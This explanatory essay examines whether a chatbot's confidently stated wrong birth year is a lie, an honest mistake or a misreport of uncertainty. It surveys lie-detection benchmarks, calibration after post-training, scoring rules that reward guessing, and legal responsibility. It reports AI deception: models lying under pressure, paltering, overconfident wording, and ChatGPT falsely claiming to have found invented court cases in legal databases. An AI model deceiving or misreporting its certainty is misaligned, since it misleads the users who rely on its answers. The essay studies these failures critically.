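Researchers who test models for lying must decide what a model believes, even when its answers vary. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured 30 models to say false things, for example in text meant for the public. They also asked about the same fact neutrally three times, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. If the neutral answers disagreed, they recorded "no belief", and nothing the model said about that fact could count as a lie. If the model consistently held a false belief and stated it, they counted it as inaccurate but not dishonest.

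In the birth-year example, the probability that three neutral answers agree is

0.45³ + 0.30³ + 0.15³ + 0.10³ ≈ 0.12

So in 88% of tests the model has no belief, and the answer 1958 isn't a lie. In almost all the others, the three neutral answers agree on a different year, usually 1961. The answer 1958 then contradicts the model's supposed belief and would count as a lie, although it differs from the neutral answers only by chance. Ren and colleagues don't check for an intention to mislead in each case, because they build that intention into the pressured prompts. An ordinary question about a novelist has no such pressure, so calling this answer a lie would misuse their test.

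Random variation is a more serious problem for their stricter measure, which runs the pressured prompt ten times and counts the model as lying if any run contradicts its belief. If a model gives 1961 with probability 0.97 and the pressure has no effect on it, at least one of ten answers will still be a different year about 26% of the time. GPT-4o's rate of lying rose from 44.5% on one run to 63.0% over ten. Much of this rise may come from GPT-4o giving in to pressure only sometimes, but this measure doesn't distinguish that from random variation.

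The rule about inconsistent answers also makes unstable models look better. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the study's lowest rates of both lying (13.1%) and explicitly honest answers (13.9%). In the remaining 73% of cases, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use a "default belief", meaning what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They check it with five answers at temperature 1, and they discard questions that the assistant gets wrong. Any statement that contradicts the default belief is then a lie, even if the model is playing a conspiracy theorist. The five answers about the novelist would agree only 2% of the time, so this question would almost never enter the data.

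Their results also suggest that a lie detector could flag 1958 just because it was an unlikely answer. They used misleading examples to make false answers more probable than true ones, then tested existing detectors that read a network's activations. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs ranged from 0.399 to 1, so some detectors partly tracked how probable an answer was.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of hallucination as 1 minus the total probability of the correct answers. It defines the probability of lying in the same way, but for a model that has been given a reason to lie, on questions where it knows the truth. Neither is a measure of belief. If the novelist was born in 1961, the probability of hallucination is 0.55, of which 1958 contributes 0.15. If telling the model to lie lowers the probability of 1961 to 0.05, the probability of lying is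 0.95, but the model would have been wrong with probability 0.55 anyway. The definition of lying therefore works well only for questions that the model nearly always gets right when it isn't told to lie.

The researchers used such questions to look for a cause of lying in Llama 3.1 8B. They switched off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. When told to lie, the model then gave false answers about as rarely as it did by mistake. So an instructed lie depends on parts of the network that aren't needed for ordinary errors, and sampling 1958 involves no instruction to lie.

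A test based only on the conversation would also miss the mismatch. One of the detectors in *Did you lie?* (2026) is a language model that reads a transcript and judges whether the assistant contradicted its own apparent belief. Under the detector's instructions, a true statement can still be a lie, so 1958 could be judged a lie even if it were correct. But a transcript containing only "She was born in 1958" doesn't show that 1961 was more probable.

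The table applies these definitions to three flat answers. In the first two columns the novelist was born in 1961. In the last she was born in 1963, but the model has learned the wrong year and repeats it almost every time.

| Definition | "1958", probability 0.15 | "1961", probability 0.45 | "1961", probability 0.97, but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | No belief in 88% of tests | No belief in 88% of tests | Honest but inaccurate in 91% of tests |
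| von Klinski and colleagues | Question almost always excluded | Question almost always excluded | Question excluded because the answer is wrong |
| Huan and colleagues | Hallucination | Correct answer | Hallucination |
| Marsili, if probabilities are credences | Lie | Borderline lie | Not a lie |

### Was 1958 an honest mistake?

People make honest mistakes when they say something false that they believe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you tell a friend "I have a cat at home", unaware that thieves have just taken it. You have said something false, but nobody would blame you.

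An error that the model repeats every time closely resembles an honest mistake. If a hundred websites copied the wrong year from one obituary, the model's answer reflects the information in its training data. The answer 1958 is different, because the network gave 1961 a higher probability before the random draw. It resembles an honest mistake only in lacking any aim to mislead.

A model may give an answer a low probability and still believe it. Gemma 2 rarely answered that Volvo makes the B58 bus, although a probe of its activations ranked Volvo above its usual answer. If a similar probe favoured 1958, the sampled answer would reflect something like the model's real view, and it would be reasonable to call it sincere. Most users can't check this, because the evidence has to come from inside the network.

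The verdict may also change later in the conversation. If the chatbot has something like a belief that 1958 is correct once its reply contains that year, a wrong age it calculates from that year is closer to an honest mistake than the wrong year was.

### Misreporting without meaning to

An unhedged answer may misreport the system's uncertainty without being a lie, just as a stuck fuel gauge misreports how much petrol is in the tank without intending to. *The Polite Liar* gives the example of a model that is 60% confident about the invention of the steam engine but answers "Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712." The paper calls such wording deceptive even when the model is perfectly calibrated, but "misleading" is fairer, since the paper also denies that models have intentions.

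This verdict applies to 1961, at a probability of 0.45, as well as to 1958, at 0.15, so it doesn't depend on an unlucky draw, though the gap is smaller for 1961. It hardly applies to the repeated error, where the confident tone matches a probability of 0.97 but the year is wrong.

Chatbots state almost everything without hedging, but they do hedge sometimes, and Liu and Cohan found that whether a model hedges carries some information about how consistent its answers are. Readers therefore have some reason to take a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. If every user instead read flat wording as only a matter of style, as people do with a railway timetable, there would be no misreport.

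It is harder to say which uncertainty the wording should express. If a reasoning trace has already ended with 1958, an answer without hedging matches the network's probability after that trace, but it misreports how likely a new run is to reach the same year.

### The charge of indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Liars have to keep track of the truth to hide it, but bullshitters don't. *Chatbot apologies* notes that people commonly say chatbots produce bullshit in this sense.

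One argument for calling such an answer bullshit is that a chatbot is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they are to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it, because its designers built it for that. Its right answers would then be bullshit as much as its wrong ones. Random sampling seems to support the argument, since the draw that selects 1958 involves no check of when the novelist was born.

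But the draw comes last, and the probabilities it uses can reflect what many sources report about her, which may be why 1961 was three times as likely as 1958. The chatbot's lack of intentions is also weak evidence that its answer is bullshit. A pocket calculator doesn't intend to tell the truth either, but nobody calls its sums bullshit, because its design ties them to the right answer. Whether the term fits a chatbot's answers depends on how closely its design and training tie them to the truth.

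In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) argues roughly that a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable guardrails can prevent this. On that view, 1958 is bullshit if the sampler picks it and the chatbot passes it straight to the user, but not if the system first checks the year against a reliable source, even if the source turns out to be wrong.

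*The Polite Liar* blames training. Raters prefer fluent, complete answers to "I don't know", so models learn to seem reliable, and the paper concludes that truth plays no part in the reward. That conclusion is too strong for mathematics problems with checkable answers, or for mistakes that raters notice. It is more plausible for questions about an obscure novelist. If a rater can't check her birth year, an unhedged "1958" gets as much reward as an unhedged "1961", and perhaps more than an honest "I'm not sure".

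*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure indifference to truth with a "Bullshit Index". It reports that training on human feedback is associated with greater indifference and more "paltering", or saying true but misleading things. If training can raise a model's indifference, then indifference isn't a fixed property of every system that predicts text. The finding therefore supports *The Polite Liar* more than it supports the general argument from intentions.

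Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects to blanket judgements and asks for concepts that pick out particular kinds of faulty output. The three birth-year answers show why this matters. Under the general argument, 1958, 1961 and the repeated error all get the same label, as would a correct answer with a probability of 0.97. But the answers 1958 and 1961 misreport uncertainty, to different degrees, while the repeated error is an honest mistake.

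When a model is nearly certain of the right answer but the sampler happens to pick a wrong one, the result is neither an honest mistake nor a misreport of uncertainty. Suppose the model gives 1961, the correct year, a probability of 0.97, and the sampler picks 1958, which has a probability of 0.01. The answer isn't an honest mistake, because the model had the right information and favored 1961. Nor does it misreport uncertainty, because the confident tone suits the answer the model almost always gives. The error is in the year the sampler picked, and hedging would only make the usual, correct answer sound less certain than it should.

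## Who or what is responsible for the confident phrasing?

Suppose a chatbot writes "She was born in 1958" about a novelist, and a user has "Born 1958" carved on her memorial before learning that she was born in 1961. The user may want to know what caused the mistake, who is to blame, and who has to pay for a new stone. These questions can have different answers. For example, a random draw can cause an error, but it can't be at fault or legally liable.

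### Changing one component at a time

A simple test for a cause is to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. Candidates include the training data, the training itself, an ambiguous question, the random draw and the reader's interpretation, all of which *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) identifies as possible sources of failure. The year and the wording need separate tests, because a change can affect one but not the other.

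In the birth-year example, a new draw would replace 1958 with another year 85% of the time, and temperature zero would always give 1961, but the sentence would sound just as sure. So the draw and the temperature help to explain why the user read 1958, but not why the sentence had no hedge. (A model trained to put a hedge before the year is an exception, because the draw then selects the hedge too.)

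The training text is a plausible, though not a measured, explanation for the confident phrasing. People who write about a novelist's birth usually know the year or look it up, and those who don't know it tend to leave it out. Sentences that begin "She was born in" therefore mostly end with a year and no hedge, and a network that learns to predict text will learn this pattern.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that more doubt in the training text would not be enough to prevent false statements. Their argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a model has never seen a person's birthday, it has learned that a date comes next but not which date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a calibrated pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They build on a method of Alan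 Turing's that uses the share of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

The result holds even if the training text has no errors and includes plenty of "I don't know" replies. But it covers only pretraining. A later stage of training could teach the model to decline such questions, so the pretraining text doesn't fully explain why a finished chatbot answers them.

### What post-training does to confidence

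Pretraining tends to correct overconfidence without anyone intending it. Suppose a model gives its top answers to some group of questions a probability of 70%, but only 60% of them are right. The model would predict its training text better if it lowered that probability, and training usually makes improvements that simple. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested this explanation on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were not, and neither were pretrained models that reasoned before answering.

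*The Alignment Paradox* compared five pretrained models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. All the models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the results. The table covers answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

| Model | Wrong answers before post-training | Wrong answers after | Share of these answers that were wrong, before | Share after |
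|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Averaging probabilities over tokens can make an answer look more certain than it is. If the four words "She was born in" each have a probability of 1 and the year has a probability of 0.77, the geometric average is 0.95. Chatbots tend to write full sentences, so some of the increase may come from predictable words around an uncertain fact.

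Chatbots receive each conversation in a format with markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. In a further experiment, the researchers removed this format and gave three post-trained models the same plain text to complete that the pretrained models had received.

| Model | Pretrained, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
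| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |

Near-certain errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama, so these counts don't support the claim in *The Alignment Paradox* that most of the increase comes from the changed weights. The format probably matters because post-training teaches a model how to reply when the format's markers are present. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a related finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when the user supplies it.

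These experiments measure probabilities, not tone. The reward model, a network that scores replies during reinforcement learning, has the most direct link to tone. It has usually been trained on people's ratings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research showing that reward models often give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are correct, which would make unhedged statements more common.

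Overconfidence depends on particular training choices, and developers can make different ones. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers restored the calibration of a small Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning by training it further to imitate correct examples. Reinforcement learning on the same questions improved accuracy but did not have the same effect on calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* also tested a change to preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. Limiting how strongly the model could favour the preferred reply cut errors made with near certainty by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

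### Why guessing pays

Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an exam where a blank answer earns nothing.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can expect a score of

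c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if c is greater than t. The table shows the rule applied to the birth-year question, assuming the model's probabilities are calibrated.

| Threshold t | Points lost for a wrong answer | Expected score for always answering 1961 | Expected score for a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
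| 0.75 | 3 | −1.20 | −1.70 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4.50 | −5.75 |

If wrong answers lose no points, a model should answer 1961 even though it will probably be wrong. If a wrong answer loses a full point, the model should answer "I don't know". 1961 is a better answer than a random draw at every threshold, so the scoring gives a model a reason to guess but not to choose 1958 over 1961.

The argument also explains the decision to answer better than it explains the confident wording. A grader that checks only the year would give "She was possibly born in 1961" the same point as "She was born in 1961." Reward models tend to score confident replies higher, which better explains the missing hedge.

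Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but it may have given less than it gave a helpful reply containing false facts. Their follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), shows how much the scoring can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it usually declined to answer. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

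Telling models about the deduction helps somewhat. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined more questions when the stated threshold was higher. But with deductions of 3 or 9 points, all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Some tests now deduct a point for each mistake. When the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced one in 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 out of 100. In the current results of *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a later version without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Its published figures imply that it answers about 59% of questions correctly and only 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, 68%, but it scores 46 because it gets about 22% wrong.

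Most of the improvement between the two Gemini models appears to come from declining to answer more often. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the original questions right and answered 88% of the rest incorrectly. This shows that developers can greatly reduce wrong answers without a similar increase in knowledge, but it doesn't show that the new scoring persuaded them to do it.

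Benchmarks affect chatbots only through the developers who use them. The 2025 paper *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations but do encourage guessing. Three of the four researchers behind the paper worked at OpenAI, and a company that blames the scoring can still decide how much weight to give it. Yona and colleagues say that providers are often unwilling to have their models decline more questions, because that would mean losing useful answers.

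### Showing one answer out of many

The interface also contributes by showing only one of the replies the model might have given. Kalai and colleagues tested an alternative in their 2026 paper. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If they were, the user would see the first answer. If not, the system would decline to answer. The figures below are calculated from the published scores.

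| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, if two agree | Wrong, if two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

In the birth-year example, two draws agree 32.5% of the time. The user would see 1958 in about 2% of cases instead of 15%, and would see no year in two-thirds. But an answer that passed the check would still be worded with complete certainty, and with calibrated probabilities it would be right only 38% of the time. To change the wording as well, the interface would have to describe the spread of answers.

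The mistake on the memorial might not have happened with a different draw, different training or a second sample. Each of these causes therefore made a difference, but none has a fixed share of the result.

### Who deserves the blame?

We usually blame people only for things they could have controlled and foreseen. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning systems can leave a "responsibility gap", because their behaviour is too unpredictable for their designers to answer for every outcome. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, apply this to chatbots that give advice. They include random generation among the features that make responsibility hard to assign, and describe responsibility as spread among designers, providers, regulators and users.

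There is a responsibility gap for the specific answer "1958", because nobody at the company chose it or could have predicted that this user would read it. But the developer can predict that the chatbot will state many unstable answers without a hedge, because researchers have measured this repeatedly. Being unable to predict a single answer is therefore a poor excuse for the overall pattern. Nobody would excuse a food company that knew one jar in a thousand contained glass just because it couldn't say which customer would get it.

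The company that trains the model seems to bear most of the responsibility for the wording, because it chooses the training method and the benchmarks and can test how well the model's hedges match the consistency of its answers. Its best defence is that nobody yet knows how to make a model's wording fully match its confidence. This would excuse some of the mismatch, but not a failure to use methods that already reduce it.

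The deployer is the business that builds the model into a product, and may also be the company that trained it. It writes the model's standing instructions and decides whether to sample more than once or to warn users. It also knows what the product is for, which matters because a guess stated as fact may be harmless in a trivia game but dangerous in an app that recommends doses of medicine.

Software developers who can set the temperature share responsibility for the answer they get, because a higher setting makes unlikely years such as 1958 more common. They are not responsible for the missing hedge, because no temperature setting would have added one.

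An ordinary user controls only what they ask and how they use the answer. Asking for caution may not help. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. Users can still be at fault for relying on an unchecked answer when a lot depends on it. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, gives a reason to be lenient. People who write fluently about a subject usually know something about it, so readers reasonably treat an expert style as a sign of knowledge, but chatbots can produce that style without the knowledge.

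The model is the weakest candidate for responsibility. Blame is supposed to matter to whoever receives it, and Butlin and Viebahn doubt that people can sanction a language model in the way assertion requires. Developers can retrain a model after a mistake, but this is closer to repairing it than to holding it responsible. Blaming the model could also protect its designers from blame.

Some legal scholars assign all the responsibility to people and organizations. *The Phantom Agent* argues that the law can treat an AI system as an agent without treating it as a person, and can attribute its conduct to identifiable human principals. Courts already do something similar when they hold employers liable for what employees do at work.

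There may be no identifiable person responsible for the phrasing. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan on how the law has handled other nonhuman entities, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. For two thousand years, these entities have acted through human officeholders, whom the law could question, prosecute or replace. AI agents act for themselves, sometimes with no such human behind them. Rajagopalan concludes that the law should concentrate on enforcement, and that making AI systems legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient. *The AI agent that bit back*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, discusses a defamatory statement by an AI bot and suggests that when no human decided what a bot would say, accountability may belong with the design of the system. The same approach works for the novelist's birth year, since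 people designed the system that stated it so flatly.

### Speaking through a machine

A company can also be responsible because it uses the chatbot as a proxy, so the chatbot's statement counts as the company's own. For example, an airline that wants customers to know its refund rules might put a chatbot on its website to explain them.

Random sampling doesn't weaken this case much. If the airline printed several versions of a brochure and handed them out at random, each customer could still hold the airline to the version they received.

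The idea of a proxy fits less well when a general-purpose chatbot answers a question about a novelist, but a company can be responsible for a product without having asserted anything. A manufacturer is responsible for a thermometer that is always wrong, even though the manufacturer never told anyone the temperature.

A user can also assert the chatbot's sentence themselves. Someone who copies "She was born in 1958" into a biography has told readers that it is true and can't avoid responsibility by explaining that a chatbot wrote it.

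### What courts have decided

Three decisions fit these three situations fairly well.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for a false statement by its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that customers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal took to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot's reply included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal still held the airline liable because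 customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, largely because of the disclaimers. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit, and OpenAI told users that the system could be wrong. The journalist also soon established that the claim was false. The court found no recoverable damages and no negligence, since knowing that a system sometimes makes mistakes isn't enough to establish negligence.

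In the third case, which Magnus describes, a judge fined two American lawyers in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it replied that it had found them in legal databases, which it could not consult. The lawyers were responsible because they had presented the decisions to the court as their own research.

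None of these outcomes depended on random sampling. The tribunal in *Moffatt* noted that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and decided the case without knowing whether the chatbot would have answered differently if asked the same question again. The rulings in *Moffatt* and *Walters* don't bind courts elsewhere, and the results might have been different if Air Canada had given a stronger warning in *Moffatt* or if the reader of ChatGPT's answer in *Walters* had been more trusting.

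Randomness can still make a claim harder to prove, because the chatbot may give the correct policy when the customer asks again or when the company investigates the complaint. Moffatt had kept a screenshot showing the chatbot's original answer.
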